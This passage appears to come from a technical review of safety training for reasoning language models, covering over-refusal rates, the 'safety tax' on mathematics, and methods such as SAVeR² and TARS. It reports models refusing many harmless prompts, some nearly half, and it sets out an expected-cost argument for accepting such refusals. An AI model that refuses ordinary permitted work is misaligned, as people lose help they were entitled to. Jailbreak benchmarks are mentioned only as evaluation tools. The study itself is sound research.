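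Zhang and colleagues call an answer "safe partial compliance" if it avoids harmful content but still engages with the request. DeepSeek-R1 complied with 87.5% of FalseReject's prompts by their ordinary measure, and with 99.7% when safe partial answers also counted as useful. Its over-refusal rate could therefore be 12.5% or 0.3%, depending on whether safe partial answers count as refusals.

For an open-ended target, neither way of counting is always right. A partial answer may be the best reply to a question with both a safe and a dangerous interpretation, but if the question was plainly harmless, a partial answer leaves out something the person needed. Telling these cases apart requires judging what a good answer should contain, as scoring a rollout does.

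A separate filter blocks some requests before they reach the model. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of biological research prompts, counts a blocked request as a refusal. Scale AI's *Fortress*, the public leaderboard for the FORTRESS benchmark, counts a blocked harmful prompt as safe but doesn't count a blocked harmless one as a refusal. A provider with an aggressive filter can therefore improve its safety score on the leaderboard without raising its over-refusal score.

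### Over-refusal in current models

The leaderboard reports a risk score and an over-refusal score for models from 2024 and 2025, and lower is better for both. A panel of judges answers a rubric's questions about dangerous content, and the risk score is the average percentage they answer yes.

| Model | Risk score | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.0 | 21.1% |
| o3 | 16.0 | 7.4% |
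| Claude 4 Opus, with reasoning | 24.8 | 1.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.4 | 13.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 version | 54.9 | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.4 | 0.5% |

Scale AI's leaderboard shows only risk scores for newer models: 13.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra, 14.2 for Gemini 4 Neon and 15.6 for Claude Fable 5.2. These are close to the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which refused a fifth of the harmless prompts. The leaderboard doesn't show whether the newer models refuse fewer of them.

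Developers' summaries of their recent models describe over-refusal in words rather than numbers. In its system card of 9 June 2026 for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports "very low rates of over-refusal" on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that on cybersecurity tasks in the programming tool Claude Code, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and makes fewer unnecessary refusals.

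A product can refuse many requests even if its model seldom refuses. Claude Fable 5 launched with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on about 8% of the tasks in one independent set of tests, mostly on science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, found that nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions were refused. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but says the company's classifiers will still block some harmless uses. These classifiers are separate from the policy, so changing the policy's reward wouldn't remove the blocks.

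Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, tested three open Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Without special safety instructions, the models refused 3 to 4% of XSTest's safe prompts and 15 to 20% of OR-Bench's hard prompts. The researchers then added one sentence telling the models not to answer questions that violate regulations. Average scores on five safety benchmarks rose by 12 to 15 percentage points, but refusals on the hard prompts rose to between 41 and 47%. Refusals on XSTest rose by less than two points, so a developer who used only that test would have missed most of the increase in over-refusal.

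### How much refusal is right

Some over-refusal may be worth accepting. Röttger and colleagues point out that an unnecessary refusal makes a model less helpful but doesn't obviously cause harm. Their example is someone who asks how to stage a massacre for a television show. The request may well be innocent, but a model that always accepts a fictional setting as a reason to answer gives people with bad intentions an easy way around its safeguards.

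A simple calculation shows how the balance depends on what is at stake. Let p be the probability that a request is malicious, H the harm from answering a malicious request and B the benefit lost by refusing a harmless one. Refusing has the lower expected cost if

pH > (1 − p)B, or equivalently p > B / (B + H)

If the harm from answering a malicious request (H) is ten times the benefit of answering a harmless one (B), refusing is better only when the chance that a request is malicious exceeds about 9%. If H is a thousand times B, the threshold falls to about 0.1%, and it can make sense to refuse hundreds of harmless requests to stop one malicious one. That ratio could justify caution with requests about biological weapons, but hardly with requests about football.

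Anthropic uses similar reasoning for Fable 5.1, choosing a wider safety margin because the model is more capable at cyberattacks. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, defends this kind of trade-off in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He argues that if a developer can't release a powerful model without strict filters, the practical alternative to sending a weaker model 5% of requests is sending it all of them. He still wants Anthropic to reduce that share to 1% and then to 0.1%, since the vast majority of requests are not malicious.

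Critics of frequent refusals can accept this calculation but dispute its numbers. B isn't always small, because some people who ask about pathogens or security flaws are working to defend against them. Knight and colleagues warn that over-refusal can hinder this work, and that broad refusals can create a false sense of security by hiding weaknesses in a model's safeguards.

H should include only the harm that a refusal would prevent, which may be little if the same help is available elsewhere. Knight and colleagues calculated a risk score of 89.0 if an attacker could choose the most compliant of their 26 models for each prompt, compared with 14.1 for the safest model alone. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of dangerous biology requests, lists only ten prompts that all 52 tested models refused. According to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, even the strongest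 safeguards offer little practical security if capable open models will answer. If a refusal prevents the harm in only one case in ten, an H of 1,000 times B falls to 100 times B, and the threshold rises from about 0.1% to about 1%.

A model can also reduce one kind of error without an equal increase in the other. Across the 32 models that Cui and colleagues tested in 2024, the correlation between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones was 0.89, which suggests that models mostly became safer by refusing more prompts of both kinds. But on Scale AI's leaderboard, Claude 4 Opus has a lower risk score than Claude 3.5 Haiku and refuses far fewer harmless prompts. SecureBio also concludes from its biology tests that a model can become safer without over-refusing.

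A developer therefore has good reason to accept false refusals where the possible harm is extreme and a refusal is likely to prevent it. Training on harmful prompts with a harm score doesn't limit false refusals to those cases. It effectively sets B to zero, so refusing is better than answering whenever there is any chance of harm, and no worse when there is none.

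## How safety training weakens reasoning

Safety training can weaken a model's reasoning as well as cause over-refusal. The model may stop thinking about risky prompts, so that its reasoning trace has little effect on its answer. It may also get worse at unrelated tasks such as mathematics, a loss that researchers call the safety tax.

These losses have different causes. If a stock refusal already earns full reward, training does not encourage the model to think about a risky prompt, and in Kim and colleagues' harmful-only runs the responses became much shorter. The safety tax arises because the same parameters serve every task, so an update that makes refusals more likely may also change how the model does algebra. Researchers can detect the tax by comparing mathematics scores before and after safety training, but they have to examine the model's reasoning traces to learn whether it thinks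 about risky prompts.

### Reasoning about risky prompts

Reasoning helps in mathematics partly because a model can try an idea and backtrack when it fails. Kim and Kumar looked for similar behaviour in four open models: Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, Olmo 3 7B and gpt-oss-20b. They gave each model 1,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of attempts to get around safeguards. A moderation program scored the reasoning trace and the answer separately, and the researchers sorted the responses into five groups by how harmful the reasoning was.

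For all four models, most responses fell into the least harmful group, so the models rarely explored a harmful reading of the prompt. When their reasoning did become harmful, the answer tended to become more harmful too. Kim and Kumar argue that such reasoning only confirms a decision the model has already made. They say this contributes to over-refusal, because a model must consider both readings of an ambiguous prompt to tell whether it can safely help.

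The correlation between harmful reasoning and harmful answers doesn't establish that the decision comes before the reasoning. The two would also be correlated if the reasoning determined the answer, or if a well-disguised prompt made both harmful. Separating these explanations would require changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes too, which this measurement did not involve.

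The low harm scores are also hard to interpret. The moderation program detects harmful text, so a trace that notes a possible blackmail plot and decides to refuse would probably score low, even though it considers the harmful reading. The prompts were also unambiguous, as Kim and Kumar acknowledge. A short, harmless trace followed by a refusal is a good response to a request for help with blackmail.

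In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) give clearer evidence that a model can learn safe answers without learning to reason well about risk. They trained three reasoning models derived from DeepSeek R1, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, using a single verdict on whether each response was safe. They trained each model once with GRPO and once with proximal policy optimization (PPO). They then used the Beyond Safe Answers benchmark, which separately grades the answer and how the trace handles the risk.

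Rewarding safe responses did not ensure sound reasoning about risk. In all six runs, at least 93% of the answers were safe, but fewer than half of the reasoning traces passed. With GRPO, the 7B model's share of safe answers rose from 72% to 99%, while its share of passing traces rose only from 25% to 27%. With PPO, the 14B model's share of passing traces fell from 38% to 12%, although the 7B model's rose to 46%, so the effect was inconsistent.

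Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, used the same method to measure exploration on risky prompts and in mathematics. They collected passages in which a 7B reasoning model reconsiders its approach, then fed them to the model before and after safety training. They measured the entropy, in bits, of its next-token predictions at words such as "wait" and "alternatively". Higher entropy means that more continuations are plausible.

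| Model | Entropy on risky prompts | Entropy on competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 0.24 | 3.12 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.12 | 2.73 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.09 | 3.00 |

Reinforcement learning reduced exploration the most on risky prompts, where the model explored very little even before this training, but largely preserved it in mathematics. Jia and colleagues regard the drop on risky prompts as an improvement because it cuts off branches that could lead to harmful text. That is reasonable for plainly harmful requests, but on an ambiguous prompt, exploring less could stop the model from finding the harmless reading.

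### The safety tax in supervised fine-tuning

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) introduced that term for the loss of performance on unrelated tasks. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a model already trained to reason, to imitate safe responses to 1,000 harmful prompts, going through the examples five times. They tried two datasets. Every response in DirectRefusal has short, fixed reasoning followed by a refusal, while SafeChain contains long reasoning traces written by another model.

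The table shows average accuracy on competition mathematics, other mathematics problems and graduate-level science questions. It also shows how often a moderation model classified answers to 1,000 harmful prompts as harmful.

| Stage | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then fine-tuned on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
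| Then fine-tuned on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model safe but left it worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. On the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 competition, its correct answers fell from 12 to 4. SafeChain reduced accuracy much less but removed only about half of the harmful answers.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because they used only SFT and included no mathematics problems in the safety stage that could have preserved the model's reasoning. Every DirectRefusal example also trained the model to think in a brief, formulaic way.

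Losing reasoning accuracy also did not reliably make models safer. A second model, LIMO32B, lost eight points on the science questions after training on SafeChain, yet its rate of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. A third, derived from DeepSeek R1, lost only one point, and its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. A larger DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain traces, so Huang and colleagues suggested that examples reduce accuracy less when they resemble the model's own writing.

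### Matching the data to the model

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. Before fine-tuning, they had the model rewrite each reasoning trace and answer in its own words. They kept the original if the rewrite exceeded 5,000 tokens or commented on the rewriting task. They then fine-tuned s1.1-7B, whose average reasoning accuracy was 57.8%, on the original or the rewritten data.

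| Safety dataset | Reasoning, original data | Reasoning, rewritten data | Safe responses, original data | Safe responses, rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |

Rewriting the DirectRefusal data recovered most of the lost accuracy but made the model slightly less safe. In another test with 600 DirectRefusal examples, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4% as the researchers increased the rewritten share from none to all. A 32B model's accuracy fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original data, but only to 60.1% with the rewritten data.

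Part of this benefit may come from greater variety rather than from a closer match to the model's style. Rewriting helped far more with DirectRefusal and R1-ACT, which use fixed templates, than with STAR-1, whose traces contain reasoning about each request. Rewriting a template a thousand times produces many different traces, which may make the model less likely to apply a single formula everywhere.

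Some of the lost mathematics accuracy may come from over-refusal. Xie and colleagues found that the fine-tuned models often repeated phrases such as "I should not answer this question", and they use this to explain why the models' answers to mathematics problems overlapped so little with those of the original model. If this explanation is right, the models scored lower partly because they refused problems they might still have been able to solve.

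The amount of training also matters. Training on ten examples was enough to raise the average share of safe responses from 38% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the dataset. But these models refused roughly half or more of the harmless prompts in XSTest. The ten examples evidently made the models refuse more often without teaching them which prompts to refuse.

### Reinforcement learning compared with fine-tuning

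Reinforcement learning reduces the mismatch in style automatically, because the policy learns from answers it writes itself. Jia and colleagues compared the two methods on the same STAR-1 prompts. For reinforcement learning, they scored the responses with a general preference reward model. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics and science tests and, in brackets, the refusal rate on AIR-Bench, a set of harmful requests.

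| Safety training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% (26%) | 67.7% (40%) |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 50.6% (41%) | 59.9% (43%) |
| SFT on SafeChain | 52.7% (25%) | 64.7% (29%) |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 54.5% (59%) | 68.1% (51%) |
| Reinforcement learning on STAR-1 prompts | 55.9% (66%) | 68.5% (58%) |

Reinforcement learning gave the best result for both models, although Qwen3-8B lost about a point on the science questions. SFT on STAR-1 did not lower the average score either. With the same prompts, reinforcement learning led by only 1.4 and 0.4 points in reasoning, while the choice of SFT dataset made a difference of up to eight points. The experiment did not measure over-refusal, and the largest model had eight billion parameters.

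Training on STAR-1 did not lower reasoning scores in Jia and colleagues' tests, but it lowered them by 17 points in Xie and colleagues' experiment. Xie and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high, which moves the parameters further from their starting values. They also used a different model and stopped responses at 5,000 tokens rather than 32,000. Jia and colleagues found no loss in a model derived from DeepSeek R1, which wrote the STAR-1 traces, or in Qwen3-8B, which comes from another developer, so being derived from R1 cannot fully explain the lack of loss. A safety tax therefore depends on the whole training recipe and cannot be attributed to the dataset or to safety alone.

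### Whether capability training weakens safety

Training a model to reason can also weaken its safety. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the model gave harmful answers far more often after its developers had taught it to reason through SFT on worked solutions. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025), a study from Amazon, examined whether RLVR on mathematics and code does the same damage.

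The theory starts from the best policy under a KL penalty, which reweights the starting model's answers by their rewards. If correct and wrong answers are equally likely to be safe, this reweighting leaves the average safety rate unchanged. Otherwise, the rate can change by at most √χ², where χ² measures how far the trained policy has moved from the starting model.

This limit is often too loose to help. Suppose the starting model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, and training raises this to nearly 1 by removing the wrong answers. Then χ² is about 1/p − 1. With p = 0.8, the limit is 0.5, so the safety rate could still change by up to 50 percentage points. With p = 0.5 or less, the limit is at least 1 and rules nothing out, because no rate can change by more than 1. The theory also treats each prompt separately. The harmful prompts in a safety test are not in the mathematics training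 set, so training affects the model's responses to them only through the parameters that all prompts share.

The experiments compared models before and after training on five sets of harmful prompts. On average, the rate of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after RLVR and rose by 24.8 points after SFT. However, the two SFT models had learned far more. Their starting model scored 13.3% on AIME 2024, and they reached 53.3% and 60.0%. The RLVR model trained from it reached only 16.7%, one more correct answer out of 30. Training that changes a model so little would be expected to preserve its safety.

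Two smaller RLVR models improved substantially in mathematics without a consistent rise in harmful answers, but they had less safe behaviour to lose because neither had started from a version trained as a chat assistant. The 32B RLVR model did have such behaviour, and *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* reports that its rate of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 15.7% on the largest prompt set but hardly changed on the other four. RLVR seems to erode safety less than SFT on long worked solutions, but these results can't show how much of the difference would remain if both methods produced equally capable models.

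### Conflicting gradients

Shared parameters also explain the safety tax, and Sun and colleagues derive its size for a single training step. The gradient of a loss points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so training moves the parameters the opposite way. Let g_s be the gradient of the safety loss, g_r the gradient of the reasoning loss and η the learning rate.

If training uses both kinds of data, with weight λ on reasoning, one step changes the parameters by −η(g_s + λg_r). A step on reasoning alone would change them by −ηλg_r, so the safety data adds a move of −ηg_s. For small steps, a move changes the reasoning loss by approximately its inner product with g_r, which is the sum of the products of matching components. The tax for the step is therefore

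tax ≈ −η⟨g_s, g_r⟩

A safety update raises the reasoning loss when the safety and reasoning gradients conflict, meaning their inner product is negative, and lowers it when the inner product is positive.

To remove the conflict, Sun and colleagues replace g_s with the closest vector whose inner product with g_r is not negative. When the gradients conflict, this is

g̃_s = g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

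The formula subtracts the part of g_s that points directly against g_r. When there is no conflict, g_s stays as it is.

For example, a model with two parameters might have a reasoning gradient of (1, 1) and a learning rate of 0.01. If the safety gradient is (−2, 1), the inner product of the two gradients is −2 + 1 = −1 and the tax is 0.01. Since ‖g_r‖² = 2, the projection adds half of (1, 1) to the safety gradient, giving (−1.5, 1.5), whose inner product with the reasoning gradient is zero. The table compares this case with a stronger conflict.

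| | Mild conflict | Strong conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gradient | (−2, 1) | (−2, −1) |
| Inner product with reasoning gradient | −1 | −3 |
| Tax without projection | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Projected safety gradient | (−1.5, 1.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| First-order tax with projection | 0 | 0 |
| Safety progress kept | 90% | 10% |

When the conflict is strong, projection protects reasoning but gives up most of the progress on safety. To reduce this loss, Sun and colleagues sample a pool of reasoning problems at each step, measure how strongly each one conflicts with the safety gradient, and keep those that conflict least. This preserves more of the safety update, but the projection then protects performance on the remaining problems rather than on those the update would harm most.

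### Rewards and training data in SAVeR²

Training begins with SFT on 100 harmful prompts, which teaches the model to assess a request, explain the danger, refuse and suggest something safe. Reinforcement learning with GRPO follows. On harmful prompts, the reward has four parts with equal weights:

- *Safety reasoning:* the trace identifies the risks in the request without developing harmful details.
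- *Non-maliciousness:* the response contains no harmful content.
- *Consistency:* the answer follows from the trace.
- *Usefulness:* the answer refuses clearly and offers constructive, safe advice.

A curt refusal with no reasoning therefore no longer gets the same score as a thoughtful one. The scores come from a judge, GPT-4o, although the paper's title calls these rewards verifiable. Another model writes guidance for each prompt in advance, listing the risks to notice, the content to avoid and the advice that would help. With this guidance, the average difference between the judge's scores and human scores fell from 0.158 to 0.101 on a scale from 0 to 1. Programs check the answers to mathematics and coding problems.

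Sun and colleagues choose prompts of medium difficulty to avoid groups with equal rewards. They sample several responses to each prompt from the fine-tuned model and define difficulty as one minus the average reward. They discard the easiest tenth and then favour prompts close to the average difficulty of the rest. A prompt one standard deviation from that average gets 61% of the maximum sampling weight, and a prompt two standard deviations away gets 14%. Training on randomly chosen prompts failed to converge.

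### Results for SAVeR²

The table shows the share of 250 WildJailbreak attacks that each model resisted, and its average score on five tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge. "Safety-only GRPO" is the training described earlier that uses a single verdict on safety.

| Model size | Attacks resisted, before | Attacks resisted, SAVeR² | Reasoning, before | Reasoning, safety-only GRPO | Reasoning, SAVeR² |
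|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.0% | 98.0% | 45.9 | 44.2 | 47.4 |
| 7B | 53.2% | 98.4% | 65.5 | 61.8 | 64.8 |
| 14B | 56.0% | 100% | 73.4 | 72.5 | 73.8 |

Safety-only GRPO lowered average scores by one to four points, far less than the 31-point drop that Huang and colleagues found with DirectRefusal. SAVeR² left the averages almost unchanged and improved reasoning about risky prompts. On Beyond Safe Answers, the 7B model's share of passing traces rose from 25% to 78%, though the reward directly trains what this test measures. Responses became slightly longer during training instead of collapsing.

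The claim that the method eliminates the safety tax is too strong, because some losses don't show in the averages. On LiveCodeBench, a test of 166 programming problems, the 7B model solved 66 before training and 56 afterwards. The 14B model lost three points on general knowledge. Sun and colleagues also trained the full DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The share of its traces that passed rose from 38% to 73%, while its general knowledge score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. They report no mathematics or programming results for this model.

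Tests with parts of the method removed suggest that projection makes a useful but small contribution. Without it, the 7B model's score fell from 93.1% to 90.6% on a set of 500 mathematics problems and from 33.7% to 32.5% on LiveCodeBench, where the drop amounts to two problems. Removing the reasoning data as well, which leaves nothing to project against, lowered the LiveCodeBench score to 30.1% and had no further effect in mathematics. The ordinary practice of mixing in reasoning problems therefore helped more on programming than projection did. These differences are small enough that repeated runs could change these conclusions.

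Protecting mathematical ability did not prevent over-refusal. On three sets of harmless prompts, the original 7B model refused 4.7% on average, while the trained model refused 47.7%. Sun and colleagues then added harmless prompts to the training data and rewarded the model for recognizing them as harmless and answering well. This reduced refusals to 22.3%, still almost five times the original rate, and average safety fell from 99.0% to 96.1%.

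The 7B safety scores in the paper's main comparison are identical to those of the version trained without harmless prompts. The reasoning scores beside them therefore probably also come from that version, which refuses nearly half of the harmless prompts. The paper gives no separate mathematics and programming scores for the version that refuses less, so it is unclear whether one model can achieve all the best results.

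### What a first-order guarantee leaves out

The formula for the tax treats the reasoning loss as a straight line around the current parameters. Real losses curve, so even a projected update can raise them. Sun and colleagues prove that the total tax over training is at most

(L/2) · Σ η² ‖g̃_s + λg_r‖²

where L measures how quickly the gradient can change and the sum runs over all training steps. Small steps keep this limit low. If the gradients stay about the same size, halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps halves the limit. But nobody knows L for a large language model, so the formula can't tell a developer how many points a model might lose.

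The proof also assumes an exact g_r, but in practice the software estimates it from a small batch of problems, with four rollouts each. An update that doesn't conflict with the estimate may still conflict with the true gradient.

Optimizers can also bring the conflict back. The proof uses plain gradient steps, but common optimizers such as AdamW rescale the step for each parameter separately. In the mild example, if the optimizer halves the step for the second parameter, the projected gradient (−1.5, 1.5) acts like (−1.5, 0.75). Its inner product with (1, 1) is then −0.75, so three quarters of the original tax returns.

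Finally, the guarantee covers only the reinforcement learning stage, not the SFT before it. With SFT alone, the paper's 7B model solved 58 LiveCodeBench problems, down from 66, so most of the final loss of ten may have occurred before the projection began. The guarantee also covers only the reasoning problems used during reinforcement learning, so it doesn't protect abilities those problems don't exercise, such as recognizing that a question about killing a computer process is harmless.

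## Choosing the starting model and the mix of training prompts

Over-refusal and the safety tax both depend heavily on the training data, so developers can influence them before reinforcement learning begins by choosing the starting model and the training prompts. For mathematics, they mainly need problems of suitable difficulty with reliable answers. For safety, they also need prompts that the model should not refuse, because otherwise training never penalizes refusal.

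### What a training set needs

A mathematics problem is useful when the policy solves it in some rollouts and fails in others. If each rollout succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of N rollouts contains both outcomes is

1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N

With eight rollouts, the chance of getting at least one success and one failure is 99% when the success rate p is 0.5, 57% when p is 0.1 and 8% when p is 0.01. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) therefore aims for a success rate of about half. It starts new rollouts from the opening of a successful attempt on hard problems, and from the opening of a failed attempt on easy ones.

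The answers also have to be hard to guess. Reflection AI filtered more than a million mathematics and science questions for Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). It removed yes/no questions and those with very common answers, such as 0 or 1, because a policy rewarded for guessing may stop working problems out. It also rewrote questions so that each had only one correct answer. For example, it changed a request to derive the moment of inertia of a disk into a request for the formula in terms of mass and radius.

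In safety training, refusing is like a guess that is right for every harmful prompt. Developers can't remove those prompts, so they add others for which refusing earns little. They still filter for difficulty, as SAVeR² does, but filtering could discard some of the prompts that the policy most needs to learn from. *RLPR* (2025), which trains with graded scores instead of right-or-wrong ones, drops prompts whose rewards vary little. If a policy refuses a harmless question in all eight rollouts, the rewards are equally low, so this kind of filter could drop the question.

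### The TARS recipe

Kim and colleagues' recipe, Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety (TARS), starts from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model that does not write reasoning traces.

A light stage of SFT comes first. The researchers took 1,000 harmful prompts from three public datasets and had DeepSeek R1 write four reasoning traces and answers for each. Removing empty traces left about 3,600 examples, which they trained on for three passes at a low learning rate, 3 × 10⁻⁵. They did not require every example to be safe, because the model only had to learn from them how to reason about a request. Reinforcement learning would later favour the safer results.

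The fine-tuned model reasoned at length but not always well. When asked for the most profitable legal interest rate on payday loans, it stated a legal maximum of 36% and then considered charging 38 or 39%.

The second stage uses GRPO on 2,000 new prompts, with eight rollouts per prompt and three passes through the data. It took between five and ten hours on four graphics processors. The prompts are of three kinds:

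| Kind of prompt | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Plan the theft and sale of intellectual property | Two public datasets and an automated search for the model's weaknesses |
| Ordinary | Suggest souvenirs to buy at a local market | UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions |
| Ambiguous | Explain how to create a clearly labelled parody account | The easier part of OR-Bench |

The harmful share, λ, ranges from 0.1 to 0.9 across runs, and the other prompts are half ordinary and half ambiguous. With λ = 0.3, there are 600 harmful, 700 ordinary and 700 ambiguous prompts.

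Training on harmful prompts teaches the policy to avoid harmful answers, but it can do that just by refusing. Ordinary prompts have a separate reward for helpfulness, so the policy has to infer what the person wants. Kim and colleagues report that this encourages reasoning on harmful prompts too. But the policy could still tell the two kinds of prompt apart by vocabulary, since a question about souvenirs sounds nothing like a request to steal trade secrets. Ambiguous prompts discourage this shortcut because they sound dangerous, yet helpful answers to them earn a reward.

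### How the harmful share affects blanket refusal

Suppose that a refusal earns 1 on a harmful prompt and 0.1 on a harmless one. A helpful answer earns 0.9 on a harmless prompt and 0.2 on a harmful one. These values are invented, but the TARS rewards could produce them. A model that refuses everything has an average reward of

λ × 1 + (1 − λ) × 0.1 = 0.1 + 0.9λ

| Harmful share, λ | Refuses everything | Answers everything | Refuses only harmful prompts |
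|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 0.7 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.99 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

A policy that refuses every prompt scores 0.72 lower than one that refuses only harmful prompts at λ = 0.1, but only 0.08 lower at λ = 0.9. When all the prompts are harmful, the two policies score the same.

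The same figures show why ambiguous prompts matter. At λ = 0.5, a model that refuses anything that sounds dangerous gets every ordinary prompt right, but it loses 0.20 by refusing the ambiguous quarter of the training set. If all the harmless prompts were ordinary, it would lose nothing.

GRPO compares rollouts for the same prompt rather than comparing these averages directly, so λ doesn't change the advantage of a refusal on any one prompt. λ determines how many prompts push the shared parameters towards refusal and how many push against it. At λ = 0.9, refusals can be rewarded on 1,800 prompts and penalized on 200.

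Those 200 prompts are only useful while the policy sometimes answers them, since GRPO can't reinforce an answer the policy never samples. A good mix of prompts therefore can't easily make up for a starting model that almost always refuses.

### Safety and compliance in the TARS experiments

Kim and colleagues trained models at five values of λ with TARS and three other methods:

- *SFT* imitates eight of DeepSeek R1's responses to each prompt.
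- *Direct preference optimization (DPO)* learns from pairs of responses, raising the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. The version here also imitates the better response.
- *Reinforcement learning without reasoning* uses the same rewards as TARS, but the model answers immediately.

Safety was measured as the defence rate on 400 harmful tasks from the HarmBench benchmark, averaged over four kinds of attack. Compliance was measured on the safe prompts in XSTest, which differ from the ambiguous prompts used in training.

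TARS gave the best trade-off between safety and compliance of the four methods. Raising λ made the TARS models safer but more likely to refuse, while the SFT and DPO models barely changed. Reinforcement learning without reasoning did better than SFT with reasoning, so the reasoning traces alone can't explain TARS's advantage.

At λ = 0.5, when the models completed their reasoning in the proper format, the TARS model withstood one kind of attack 94% of the time, compared with 73% for the SFT model. Against another kind, the rates were 93% and 83%.

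The comparison may be somewhat unfair to SFT. SFT copies whatever DeepSeek R1 wrote, and R1 often complies with harmful requests, so adding harmful prompts does not necessarily add safe examples. Kim and colleagues tried using the TARS rewards to select the best eight of 16 responses, but this didn't help much. The main SFT and DPO runs also used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, ten times the rate in the light first stage. The additional SFT runs went no lower than 10⁻⁴, so SFT with a lower rate might have done better.

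TARS also achieved a better trade-off than Llama 3.1 8B, which has more than five times as many parameters. It slightly outperformed a Llama model trained with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful content. A Mistral model trained the same way learned to produce gibberish, another harmless but unhelpful response.

### Reasoning length by topic

Kim and colleagues measured the length of the λ = 0.5 model's responses on SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that a model might be expected to refuse. The averages below are in tokens.

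| Topic | Reasoning | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 290 | 165 |
| Help with crimes or civil wrongs | 306 | 249 |
| Potentially inappropriate topics | 372 | 316 |
| Potentially unqualified advice | 457 | 609 |

They conclude that the model adapts its reasoning to how ambiguous a request is. When asked for the meanest possible insult, it thought briefly and declined. When asked how to remove a car's driver-assistance system, it considered the law, the risks and why an owner might want it removed.

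The pattern fits their explanation, but the topics differ in more than ambiguity. Advice needs longer answers than refusals, so the model may reason for longer only because it has more to write. Measuring reasoning lengths on the same prompts before reinforcement learning would help show how much of the pattern came from training.

Kim and colleagues also examined the model's internal representations of prompts before it starts to reason. They reduced these representations to points on a plane and measured the margin by which a line could separate attacks from harmless but ambiguous prompts. Carnegie Mellon University's *TARS*, the project's website, lists margins of 2.21 for TARS, 1.45 for DPO, 1.03 for SFT and 0.88 for reinforcement learning without reasoning. The last method had the smallest margin but a better trade-off than SFT, so the margin is at best a rough guide to behaviour.

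### Why heavy fine-tuning can limit later learning

SFT raises the probability of each token in a written example and lowers that of the alternatives. After many passes, a model may give almost all the probability to one continuation where several would be reasonable.

Suppose the harmless reading of an ambiguous prompt appears in 10% of a lightly trained model's traces and 0.5% of a heavily trained model's. In a group of eight traces, the chance that at least one includes this reading is 57% for the first model and 4% for the second. Reinforcement learning can rarely strengthen this line of thought in the second model because the model rarely samples it.

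To test the effect of heavier fine-tuning, Kim and colleagues raised the learning rate to 10⁻⁴ and doubled the number of passes to six. The model's error on held-out examples began to rise, a sign that it was memorizing the training set. After reinforcement learning, varying λ produced a narrower range of trade-offs, and worse ones, than with light SFT.

They attribute this to a loss of diversity. To support this explanation, they sampled eight answers to each harmless training prompt before reinforcement learning and scored them with the reward model.

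| Learning rate in SFT | Average of eight | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.893 | 0.947 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ (TARS) | 0.912 | 0.950 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴, more passes | 0.849 | 0.912 |

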